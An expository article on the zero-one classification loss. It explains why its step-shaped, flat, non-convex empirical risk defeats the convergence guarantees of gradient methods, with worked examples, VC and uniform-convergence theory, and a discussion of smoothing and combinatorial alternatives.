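# The zero-one loss: why gradient methods have no guarantees for it, and what is used instead

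## The zero-one loss and empirical risk

The zero-one loss measures the error of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average over a set of examples is the error rate. For example, a spam filter that mislabels 2 emails in 100 has an average zero-one loss of 0.02. Researchers usually judge a finished classifier by its error rate, but they almost never train one on the zero-one loss. Training means adjusting a classifier's parameters until some loss on the training examples is small, usually by following the gradient, the slope of the loss. The average zero-one loss is a step function of the parameters. It is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the theorems that justify gradient descent do not apply to it.

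### Scores, margins and mistakes

With two categories, it is convenient to label them +1 and −1. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and a classifier is a rule that gives each input one of the two labels. Most classifiers compute a real number, the score, from the input and their parameters $w$, and then predict the sign of the score. The margin is the true label times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The zero-one loss depends only on the sign of the margin. Conventions differ for a score of exactly zero, but many authors count it as a mistake.

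The simplest classifier of this type is the halfspace, or linear classifier. Its score is the inner product $\langle w, x\rangle = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, where $w$ is a vector of weights. For $w = (2, -1)$ and $x = (1, 3)$, the score is $2 - 3 = -1$, so the prediction is −1. If the true label is −1, the margin is +1 and the loss is 0. If the true label is +1, the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.

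The inputs with score zero form a flat boundary (a line when $d = 2$, a plane when $d = 3$) that cuts the input space in two. With the score above, the boundary passes through the origin, and the halfspace is called homogeneous. Subtracting a nonzero threshold from the score moves the boundary away from the origin. This adds little complication, because one can append the constant 1 to every input and treat the threshold as one more weight, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) point out in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. Much of the theory of the zero-one loss concerns halfspaces, and the last layer of a neural network with two output classes is a halfspace acting on features that the earlier layers compute.

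Suppose now that there are $n$ training examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, independent draws from some unknown distribution. The empirical risk is the fraction that the classifier gets wrong,

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{the classifier with parameters } w \text{ mislabels } x_i],$$

and the population risk $F(w)$ is the probability that the same classifier mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution. Anyone with the data can compute $f$. Nobody can compute $F$, which is the quantity that matters. Empirical risk minimisation is the obvious response: pick the $w$ with the smallest $f(w)$ and trust that $F(w)$ is small too.

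That trust needs an argument, because $f$ can be zero while $F$ is large. For example, a classifier could store the training examples, return the stored label for each of them and predict −1 for every other input. It would have $f = 0$, but if half of all new inputs have the label +1, it would be wrong on about half of them.

### Gradient descent and what counts as a guarantee

The gradient of a function at $w$ is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction the function rises fastest. Gradient descent starts at some $w_0$ and repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \nabla f(w_t)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Computing the full gradient on a large sample is slow, so practitioners estimate it from one example or a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Both methods use only the slope, exact or estimated,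 at the points they visit.

A guarantee for such a method is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, a given number of steps reaches a given accuracy. The Perceptron, an algorithm for halfspaces that Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, has a simple one. The algorithm starts at $w = 0$. It then repeatedly finds a training example whose margin is zero or negative and adds $y_i x_i$ to $w$, which raises that example's margin by the squared length of $x_i$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that if some weight vector gives every training example a margin of at least 1, the Perceptron stops after at most $(RB)^2$ updates with no training mistakes left, where $B$ is the length of the shortest such vector and $R$ is the length of the longest input.

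If no halfspace labels all the training examples correctly, the theorem doesn't apply and the algorithm never stops, because there is always another mistake to correct. Even when such a halfspace exists, the algorithm may need many steps, since $B$ can grow exponentially with $d$. When the Perceptron does stop, its zero-one loss is zero, but its updates are gradient steps on a different function, which penalizes each mistake in proportion to how negative the margin is.

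### Why counting training mistakes is sound

Start with a single classifier that someone chose before seeing the data. Each training example is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability $F(w)$, and $f(w)$ is the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

$$P\big(|f(w) - F(w)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

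Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $n$ to 10,000 gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$. With 95% probability, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. This holds for any distribution and any classifier, however complicated, as long as the choice of classifier did not depend on the sample.

Training violates that condition because it uses the data to pick the classifier that seems best on them, which favours classifiers that were merely lucky. The remedy is to impose the stronger requirement that $f$ be close to $F$ at every parameter at once, which is called uniform convergence. For a finite list of $M$ classifiers, adding up the failure probabilities gives the bound $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The error bar grows slowly with $M$ because it depends on $M$ only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples, going from one fixed classifier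 to a million candidates widens the 95% error bar from 1.4 percentage points to about 3.0.

Halfspaces have infinitely many possible weight vectors, so this sum cannot be used for them directly. But many weight vectors produce identical labels on any given set of points, so only the number of distinct labellings the class can produce matters. The standard measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can label three points in all eight possible ways if the points are not all on one line, but no set of four points allows all sixteen labellings. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The VC dimension of halfspaces in the plane is therefore 3, and in general it is $d + 1$, or $d$ for homogeneous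 halfspaces.

Once the number of points exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings a class can produce grows only polynomially with the number of points. For homogeneous halfspaces with 10 weights and 10,000 points, *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a bound of about $10^{34}$ labellings, out of roughly $10^{3010}$ possible ones. The bound's natural logarithm is only about 79, so an argument close to the one for finite classes still works. A rigorous proof takes some care because the set of distinct labellings depends on the sample.

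Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that for classifiers uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recount how later work sharpened the sample size. The 1971 argument needed an extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which a series of refinements removed. For a class of VC dimension $d$, accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the worst-case number of examples is now known up to a constant:

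$$n \;\approx\; \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Doubling the VC dimension requires about twice as much data for the same error bar, and it takes four times as much data to halve the error bar. The VC dimension of a class is usually close to its number of parameters, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class with a single parameter $\theta$, which labels a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(\theta x)$, and its VC dimension is infinite. The formula is also uninformative when $d$ is as large as $n$, since an error bar of 100 points rules nothing out. This is normally the case for large neural networks, so the theorem alone explains little about them.

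Where uniform convergence does hold, it justifies empirical risk minimisation in one line. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $f$ and $F$ over all parameters. Let $\hat w$ be a parameter whose empirical risk is within $\tau$ of the smallest possible, and let $w$ be any competitor. Then

$$F(\hat w) \le f(\hat w) + \Delta \le f(w) + \tau + \Delta \le F(w) + \tau + 2\Delta.$$

The first and last steps use the uniform gap, and the middle step uses the fact that $\hat w$ nearly minimises the empirical risk. An exact minimiser is unnecessary. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) states that a classifier within $\varepsilon/4$ of the smallest empirical risk is good enough for overall accuracy $\varepsilon$.

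That line does not require $f$ or $F$ to be continuous or to have a useful gradient. In *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness*, Nguyen, Westerhout and Guo (2026) build a general theory on this observation. Sample average approximation, which is common across operations research and statistics, replaces an expectation that can't be computed with an average over a sample and then optimises the average. Earlier convergence results assumed that the sampled objectives were continuous, and often Lipschitz (a bounded change in value for each unit moved). Nguyen and colleagues drop both assumptions and show that the smallest value of the average converges to the smallest value of the expectation at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, as does the population risk of near-minimisers. The zero-one loss is one of their worked examples, for halfspaces and for neural networks of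 a fixed design, provided the parameters and data are bounded and a technical measurability condition holds.

Their result on finding the best parameters is weaker than their result on matching the lowest risk, and it also requires the population risk to rise at least in proportion to some power $\kappa$ of the distance from the set of best parameters. The distance from the estimate to that set then shrinks like $n^{-1/(2\kappa)}$. With $\kappa = 2$, getting ten times closer takes ten thousand times as much data.

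All of this assumes we already have a near-minimiser of $f$ and leaves open how to find one. Nguyen and colleagues mention branch-and-bound, a family of exhaustive searches that return a solution and a certified bound on how far it can be from the best. Gradient methods provide no such bound for the zero-one loss.

### Clean labels, noisy labels and opt

The smallest population zero-one risk that any classifier in the chosen class achieves, written opt, depends on the labels. For halfspaces, theorists distinguish several conditions on the labels, from mildest to harshest.

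Data are separable if some halfspace labels everything correctly, so opt is 0. Under random classification noise, a halfspace produces the true labels and then each label flips independently with the same probability $\eta < 1/2$, so opt is $\eta$. Under Massart noise, the flip probability $\eta(x)$ may vary with the input in an unknown way but is at most $\eta < 1/2$, and opt is the average flip probability. If labels flip 10% of the time on half of the inputs and 30% of the time on the other half, opt is 20% and the bound $\eta$ is 30%. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives an equivalent description in which, with probability $\eta$, an adversary chooses the label and may leave it correct.

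Under adversarial label noise, the labels may be wrong in any pattern and need not come from a true halfspace. Learning in this setting is called agnostic. A learner cannot guarantee a small risk, so it succeeds if its risk is at most opt $+\ \varepsilon$.

Uniform convergence holds under every one of these conditions, because the theorem makes no assumption about the distribution. Cleaner labels do reduce the amount of data needed. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settle by how much (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the field's name for guarantees with an $\varepsilon$ and a $\delta$). Up to a constant, and leaving out the dependence on $\delta$, the best achievable excess over opt is

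$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{opt}\cdot d}{n}} + \frac{d}{n}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this comes to about 1.1 percentage points when opt is 10% and 0.1 points when opt is 0. These figures leave out the theorem's constant, which is 700 million, so they show only the scaling. The proof uses a more elaborate learner than empirical risk minimisation, one that may return a classifier outside the class. Empirical risk minimisation itself achieves the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate when opt is well above zero, and loses only logarithmic factors nearer to zero.

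The difficulty of finding a halfspace that minimizes training mistakes depends heavily on the labels. If the data are separable, finding a halfspace with no mistakes is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. If they are not, finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general.

In a 2003 tutorial, the computer scientist Avrim Blum asked whether an efficient algorithm could reach 49% error, barely better than tossing a coin, on a disjunction whose labels carry 1% Massart noise. A disjunction is an "or" of yes-or-no features, which is a special kind of halfspace. Theorists already knew that a number of examples polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ contains enough information to reach opt $+\ \varepsilon$, but nobody had an efficient algorithm for even the 49% target until Diakonikolas and colleagues found one in 2019. Their algorithm reaches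 $\eta + \varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the noise ceiling. In the example with two flip rates, that means 30% error, when 20% is possible.

For a class of limited complexity, a moderate sample makes $f$ close to $F$ over the whole parameter space, so any parameter that nearly minimises $f$ also nearly minimises $F$. Finding such a parameter is difficult because the gradient of $f$ is zero at almost every $w$, which leaves gradient descent, the standard method, with no direction to move in.

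## Why the zero-one loss is discontinuous, flat and non-convex

Suppose five training examples lie at the points $x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$ and have the labels −, +, −, +, +. A classifier with one parameter, the threshold $t$, predicts + when $x$ is greater than $t$. No threshold classifies all five correctly, because the + at 2 lies to the left of the − at 3. The mistakes at a given $t$ are the + examples at or below it and the − examples above it.

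| Threshold $t$ | Examples it gets wrong | Empirical risk $f(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1, 3 | 0.4 |
| from 1 up to 2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| from 2 up to 3 | 2, 3 | 0.4 |
| from 3 up to 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| from 4 up to 5 | 2, 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 and above | 2, 4, 5 | 0.6 |

The lowest risk is 0.2, and $f$ reaches it on two separate intervals with worse thresholds between them. The graph has jumps, it is flat between the jumps, and it is not convex. Many useful functions have only one of these properties, though writers often conflate them.

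### Jumps

A function $g$ is continuous at a point $a$ if $g(x)$ approaches $g(a)$ as $x$ approaches $a$. But $f(1.999) = 0.2$ and $f(2) = 0.4$, and the gap stays 0.2 however close the input gets to 2 from below. So $f$ is discontinuous at 2, and likewise at 1, 3, 4 and 5. It is not Lipschitz either, since its average slope between $2 - h$ and $2$ is $0.2/h$, which exceeds any fixed constant for small enough $h$. With more data, each jump is smaller, normally $1/n$, but there are more jumps.

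The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - m)$ for an example with margin $m$, is non-smooth in a milder way than the zero-one loss. Its slope switches from −1 to 0 at $m = 1$, so it has no derivative there, but it is continuous and never changes by more than the margin does. Penalties such as $\sqrt{|w|}$, which the general theory of Nguyen and colleagues also covers, are intermediate cases. $\sqrt{|w|}$ is continuous but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near zero. The term "non-smooth" applies to all three functions, so it gives little idea of how severe the problem is.

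### Flat between the jumps

At $t = 2.5$ the derivative of $f$ is zero, because the risk is 0.4 at every threshold from 2 up to 3. The derivative is also zero at every other $t$ except the five jump points. It is therefore "zero almost everywhere", which means that the exceptions have total length zero (in higher dimensions, volume zero). A starting point drawn from a continuous distribution misses them with probability 1.

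If gradient descent starts at $t = 4.6$, where the risk is 0.4 and the gradient is 0, the update gives $4.6 - \alpha \cdot 0 = 4.6$ for any step size $\alpha$. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes this as being stuck at initialisation. Estimating the gradient from a random batch doesn't help, because the loss on each example is also flat.

The hinge loss is also flat where the margin exceeds 1, but the loss there is already zero. The zero-one loss is flat even where the prediction is wrong.

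A Lipschitz function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere must be constant, because changes in its value can be recovered by integrating its gradient. The zero-one risk has zero gradient almost everywhere but is not constant, so it cannot be Lipschitz. All of its variation happens at the jumps, where it has no derivative, so the jumps matter even though they form a set of measure zero.

### Not convex

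A function is convex if, between any two points, its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. The risk $f$ is 0.2 at both $t = 1.5$ and $t = 3.5$, so the line joining those points has height 0.2 at the midpoint. But $f(2.5) = 0.4$, so $f$ is not convex. For a convex function, any point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is also lowest overall, but this need not hold for a non-convex function.

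More data would not make the zero-one loss convex. If a convex function rises between two points on a line, it must keep rising at least as steeply beyond them, so it eventually passes any ceiling. An error rate never exceeds 1, so it can be convex over the whole parameter space only if it is constant. *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification* (Nguyen and Sanner, 2013) traces the non-convexity to the fact that a misclassified point adds the same loss however far it lies from the boundary, which also makes the loss robust to outliers.

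Gradient descent can still find a minimum of a non-convex function. For example, $w^4 - w^2$ is smooth and non-convex, with minima at about −0.71 and 0.71, and with small steps gradient descent reaches one of them from any starting point except zero. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1 + e^m)$, is a smooth S-shaped version of the zero-one step.

| Loss at margin $m$ | Continuous | Smooth | Convex | Slope where the prediction is wrong |
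|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | no | no | no | 0 |
| Hinge, $\max(0, 1-m)$ | yes | no | yes | −1 |
| Logistic, $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ | yes | yes | yes | between −1 and −1/2 |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^m)$ | yes | yes | no | negative, fading to 0 for very negative $m$ |

### Cells in weight space

For a homogeneous halfspace, multiplying $w$ by a positive number also leaves the risk unchanged, because no score changes sign. That is, $f(cw) = f(w)$ for every $c > 0$. The risk depends only on the direction of $w$, so the best $w$ is never unique. The logistic loss does depend on the length of $w$, since doubling $w$ lowers the loss when every margin is positive.

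For a fixed training input $x_i$, the weight vectors $w$ that give a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to $x_i$. On one side of it the classifier labels the example correctly and the loss is 0, and on the other side the loss is 1. The loss on one example is therefore a single step as a function of $w$.

The $n$ hyperplanes divide the weight space into cells. Inside a cell no score changes sign, so every prediction stays the same and $f$ is constant. Each cell is a convex cone, because if two weight vectors produce the same signs, their sum and any positive multiple of either produce those signs too.

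The five-point example fits this picture if each input becomes the pair $(x, 1)$ and the threshold becomes a second weight. Five lines through the origin then cut the plane of weights into ten wedges. Six of them are the rows of the first table, and the other four belong to classifiers that predict + when $x$ is *less* than a threshold. In order around the origin, the risks are 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The wedge with risk 0.6 between the two at 0.8 is a third local minimum, where the classifiers predict + for the inputs 1 and 2 and − for the rest. A search that moved to a neighbouring wedge only when that lowered the risk would stop there, with three times the lowest possible risk.

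In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover gave the number of ways a homogeneous halfspace can label $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, which is also the number of cells:

$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For $n = 5$ and $d = 2$ this is $2(1 + 4) = 10$, as above. For 100 points in 10 dimensions it is about 3.8 trillion, out of roughly $10^{30}$ possible labellings. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the count to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli, and its two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826.

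*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof by induction, which can be stated in terms of cells. Adding an example adds a hyperplane, which splits every cell it passes through in two and leaves the others whole. The new hyperplane has $d - 1$ dimensions, and the old hyperplanes cut it into $C(n, d-1)$ pieces, one for each cell it passes through. So $C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1)$. A single example gives two cells, and repeating the step produces the formula.

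The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) says that real data usually violate this because they concentrate on structures of lower dimension than the space they sit in. The count is then smaller. For example, suppose that three vectors in three dimensions are linearly independent and a fourth is the sum of the first two. The fourth score must be positive if the first two are positive, and negative if they are negative, so there are 12 cells instead of the 14 in Cover's formula. The paper proves upper and lower bounds for the general case.

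The number of cells is finite, so picking the best cell gives the best $w$. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) states that searching Cover's list of labellings is equivalent to searching the whole continuous space. With a threshold and $D$ input features, the list grows like $n^D$, so algorithms that go through it are practical only in low dimensions.

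### How adding steps creates minima

The step that a single example contributes has only one valley, because all the weight vectors that label the example correctly lie in one connected half of the space. Adding steps together can create a second valley. In the five-point example, two steps down and three steps up along the $t$ axis are enough to produce two minima. This cannot happen with hinge losses, because a sum of convex functions is convex.

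The walls of a cell are the pieces of hyperplane that bound it. Crossing a wall changes the prediction on exactly one example, which lowers $f$ by $1/n$ if the classifier got that example wrong and raises it by $1/n$ if it got it right. A cell is therefore lower than all its neighbours exactly when its classifier correctly labels the examples that form its walls, however many others it gets wrong. In the valley with risk 0.6, the walls come from the inputs 2 and 3, which the classifier labels correctly. Its three mistakes are on 1, 4 and 5, whose lines do not border the cell.

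Cover and Efron's counts imply that the average number of walls per cell approaches $2(d-1)$ as $n$ grows, and it is already about 18 for 100 points in 10 dimensions. If the labels are coin tosses, a cell with $q$ walls has a lower loss than all its neighbours with probability $2^{-q}$. Summing over the 3.8 trillion cells gives an expected total of at least 15 million such local minima. The number will be different for labels that follow the inputs, but this gives some idea of how many local minima a local search may face.

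In a weaker sense, a point is a local minimum if no point in some small ball around it has a lower value. Every point inside a cell is a local minimum in this sense, even in the worst cell, because the loss is the same throughout a small enough ball. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, warn that gradient descent can become trapped in a potentially very large number of local minima. In the weak sense, it is trapped wherever it starts. The valleys are an obstacle for methods that can cross walls, which gradient descent can't do.

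Whether points on the walls are also local minima depends on how one treats a score of zero. *Quadratic Convergence of Smoothing Newton's Method for 0/1 Loss Optimization* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) counts it as correct. Points on the walls are then weak local minima too, since a tiny move can turn a tie into a mistake but cannot repair an existing mistake. Zhou and colleagues also compute the subdifferential, a set of slopes that replaces the derivative where none exists. For a single step, it is $\{0\}$ away from the jump and all the non-negative numbers at the jump. Zero belongs to the set everywhere, so the usual first-order test for a minimum rules out no point.

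### The population risk can be smooth

All this concerns the empirical risk $f$. The population risk $F$ is often much better behaved. For example, let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, with label + exactly when $x > 0.5$. The threshold classifier errs when $x$ falls between $t$ and 0.5, so $F(t) = |t - 0.5|$. This function is continuous and convex, and its slope is −1 below the best threshold and +1 above it, so the sign shows which way to move $t$. On a large sample, uniform convergence brings the values of $f$ close to those of $F$, but the slope of $f$ is still zero almost everywhere.

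With noisy labels, the empirical risk $f$ also has local minima that the population risk $F$ lacks. Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2018), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, plot a one-dimensional zero-one risk for 5,000 examples beside its population version. The two curves are uniformly close, but the empirical one has local minima far worse than any in the population risk. They also note that $F$ can be smooth when the data come from a smooth density, even though the loss is discontinuous.

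This effect can also occur without jumps. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) proves that, for a non-smooth, non-convex objective, the chance of a sharp local minimum that exists only in the sample stays above 13.6% as the sample grows.

### Neural networks and several classes

The training accuracy of a neural network, which is one minus its zero-one risk, is flat in the weights for the same reason. With the usual activation functions, the score of each training input is a continuous function of the weights. If no score is exactly zero, a small enough change in the weights leaves every sign unchanged, and so the accuracy is unchanged too. The boundaries between plateaus are now curved surfaces, and Cover's formula no longer gives the number of regions, though it still applies to the last layer when the earlier layers are fixed. Part of the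 invariance to length also remains, since multiplying all the last-layer weights, including the constant term, by the same positive number changes no prediction.

With more than two classes, a classifier typically computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Unless two classes tie for the highest score, a small enough change in the parameters doesn't change the prediction. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that there is almost no signal for improving the parameters step by step, so the remaining option is to try many values and keep the best.

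## Which gradient guarantees fail, and at which assumption

Every convergence theorem for gradient descent assumes some link between a function's slope at one point and its values at other points. Convexity provides such a link, and so do weaker conditions such as smoothness or Lipschitz continuity. The zero-one risk has no such link because its slope is zero on every plateau, whatever the height of the neighbouring plateaus.

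### Convex Lipschitz functions

The subgradient method extends gradient descent to convex functions with kinks, such as the hinge loss. A kink has no gradient, so the method uses a subgradient there, which is any vector $g$ that satisfies

$$f(u) \ge f(w) + \langle g, u - w\rangle \quad \text{for every } u.$$

A vector $g$ is a subgradient at $w$ if the plane that touches the graph at $w$ with slope $g$ never rises above the graph. Where a convex function has a gradient, the gradient is its only subgradient.

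Suppose $f$ is convex and Lipschitz with constant $G$, and the method starts within distance $R$ of a minimiser $w^*$. It takes $T$ steps $w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha g_t$ with $\alpha = R/(G\sqrt{T})$. The average of the points it visits has a risk of at most $f(w^*) + RG/\sqrt{T}$. With $R = 10$ and $G = 1$, the risk after a million steps is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the minimum.

The proof follows the squared distance to $w^*$:

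$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 = \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\alpha\langle g_t, w_t - w^*\rangle + \alpha^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Convexity makes the inner product at least the gap $f(w_t) - f(w^*)$, so a step from a point with a large gap brings $w$ closer to $w^*$, apart from an error of at most $\alpha^2G^2$ in the squared distance. Summing over the $T$ steps bounds the average gap by $R^2/(2\alpha T) + \alpha G^2/2$, and the chosen $\alpha$ makes each term $RG/(2\sqrt{T})$.

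For the zero-one risk, the proof fails at the convexity step. In the five-point example, the slope at $t = 4.6$ is 0 and the risk is 0.4, so if the subgradient inequality held, the risk would be at least 0.4 at every threshold. But the risk at $t = 1.5$ is 0.2. The Lipschitz assumption also fails, but the proof uses it only to bound the length of $g_t$, which is 0 wherever the gradient exists.

Stochastic gradient descent has a similar theorem. Its standard assumptions, given in the survey *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), are that the random gradient equals the true gradient on average and has bounded variance. For convex functions, the error then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the target is the empirical risk $f$, zero-one gradients from random batches meet both conditions, because they and the gradient of $f$ are all zero.

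### Smooth functions and the empty guarantee

No efficient method can find the global minimum of every non-convex function, so theorists settle for a point with a small gradient. The standard theorem assumes that $f$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient is Lipschitz with some constant $L$. If $\Delta$ is the gap between $f(w_0)$ and the lowest value of $f$, then $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $1/L$ give

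$$\min_{t < T}\|\nabla f(w_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2L\Delta}{T}.$$

The number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ is therefore proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the number of parameters. In general, no method that uses only gradients can improve on that rate, as Kornowski (2026) recounts in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*.

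The proof depends on an inequality called the descent lemma,

$$f(u) \le f(w) + \langle \nabla f(w), u - w\rangle + \frac{L}{2}\|u - w\|^2.$$

The smoothness inequality limits how far the function can rise above its tangent plane. Substituting $u = w - \nabla f(w)/L$ shows that each step lowers $f$ by at least $\|\nabla f(w)\|^2/(2L)$. The total decrease cannot exceed $\Delta$, so at least one of the $T$ gradients must be small.

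The zero-one risk violates the descent lemma at every upward jump. In the five-point example, the risk is 0.2 with slope 0 at $t = 1.999$ and 0.4 at $t = 2$. The lemma would require $0.4 \le 0.2 + \frac{L}{2}(0.001)^2$, which needs an $L$ of at least 400,000. Starting ten times closer to the jump needs an $L$ a hundred times larger, so no finite constant works.

Gradient descent on the zero-one risk still reaches a stationary point, as the theorem concludes, because the gradient is already zero at almost every starting point. This guarantee is worthless, since a method that does nothing also satisfies it.

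The same conclusion is somewhat informative for a smooth function such as $w^4 - w^2$, because only three points are stationary and the method lowers $f$ at every step on the way to one of them. For the zero-one risk, every point except the jumps is stationary.

Rounding off the steps makes the theorem apply, but may not make it useful. If a steep sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{m/s})$ with $s = 0.01$, replaces the step at margin $m = 0$, the result is smooth with $L$ about 960 for inputs of length 1. But an example with margin −1 contributes a slope of only about $4 \times 10^{-42}$, so a classifier that gets every example wrong with that margin passes any practical test for a stationary point.

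### Saddle points

A zero gradient can also occur at a saddle point, which is a minimum along some directions and a maximum along others. The function $u^2 - v^2$ has one at the origin. Theorems about escaping saddle points guarantee more than a zero gradient, but they need stronger assumptions.

Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018) summarise these results in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*. The function must be bounded, and its gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) must both be Lipschitz, the Hessian with constant $\rho$. An approximate local minimum is a point where the gradient is shorter than $\varepsilon$ and the curvature is above $-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ in every direction. Suitable gradient methods, such as gradient descent with occasional small random nudges, find such a point in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the constants.

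The Lipschitz Hessian guarantees that downward curvature persists for some distance. If the curvature along some direction is $-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$, then moving a distance $r$ along it, with the sign chosen so that the gradient does not point uphill, changes the function by at most

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}\,r^2 + \tfrac{\rho}{6}r^3.$$

At $r = \sqrt{\varepsilon/\rho}$ the drop is $\frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\varepsilon^3/\rho}$, or about 0.0003 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\rho = 1$. The function is bounded below, so the method can make only a limited number of drops this large.

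Inside a cell of the zero-one risk, the Hessian is the zero matrix, so every point there passes the curvature test as well as the gradient test, and the stronger guarantee is just as empty. Random nudges don't help gradient descent here because they lead to another point with zero gradient, even if they cross into another cell. They help near a true saddle because the gradient there grows as the parameters move away.

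Jin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making the smoothness assumptions about the population risk $F$. They assume only that $f$ is close to $F$ in value, and never differentiate $f$.

### Lipschitz functions with kinks

A large body of theory drops both convexity and smoothness but still assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz, at least near each point, so it does not cover the zero-one risk. The main motivation for this theory is neural networks with ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$ and so have a kink at $z = 0$.

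A Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere, by Rademacher's theorem. The Clarke subdifferential extends the gradient to the remaining points. At $w$, it consists of all limits of gradients at points approaching $w$, and all weighted averages of those limits. For $f(w) = |w|$, the gradients near 0 are −1 and 1, so the Clarke subdifferential at 0 is the interval from −1 to 1. A point is Clarke stationary if its Clarke subdifferential contains zero.

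Clarke stationary points are hard to approximate. The slope of $|w|$ has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so a small gradient can't be used to detect that a minimum is near. For general Lipschitz functions, no algorithm can find approximate Clarke stationary points in finite time, according to *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (2025). Kornowski also cites a proof that getting near a point with a small subgradient can take exponentially many steps in the dimension.

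In 2020 Jingzhao Zhang and co-authors avoided this with a weaker target, based on a 1977 idea of A. A. Goldstein. A point $w$ is $(\delta, \varepsilon)$-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the Clarke subgradients at points within a distance $\delta$ of $w$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. With $f(w) = |w|$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the point $w = 0.05$ qualifies for every $\varepsilon$, because $f$ has slopes of both −1 and 1 within that distance, and their average is zero.

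Goldstein's method works as follows. Let $g$ be the shortest weighted average of the gradients in the ball, and suppose it is longer than $\varepsilon$. By a standard property of the shortest vector in a convex set, every gradient in the ball then has an inner product of at least $\|g\|^2$ with $g$. So $f$ falls along the whole segment from $w$ to $w - \delta u$, where $u = g/\|g\|$, and

$$f(w - \delta u) - f(w) = -\int_0^\delta \langle \nabla f(w - su), u\rangle\, ds \le -\delta\varepsilon.$$

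If the starting gap is $\Delta$, at most $\Delta/(\delta\varepsilon)$ such steps are possible. The method doesn't have access to $g$, but at each step it can approximate $g$ well enough from about $G^2/\varepsilon^2$ gradients in the ball, where $G$ is the Lipschitz constant. The total is of order $\Delta G^2/(\delta\varepsilon^3)$ gradients. With $\Delta = G = 1$ and $\delta = \varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 100 million, compared with about 10,000 for a smooth function with $L = 1$, ignoring constants.

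The integral is the step that uses the Lipschitz assumption, with Clarke subgradients wherever the path runs along a kink. For the zero-one risk, the integral leaves out the jumps. In the five-point example, the risk rises by 0.2 between $t = 1.5$ and $t = 2.5$, but the integral of its slope over that interval is 0.

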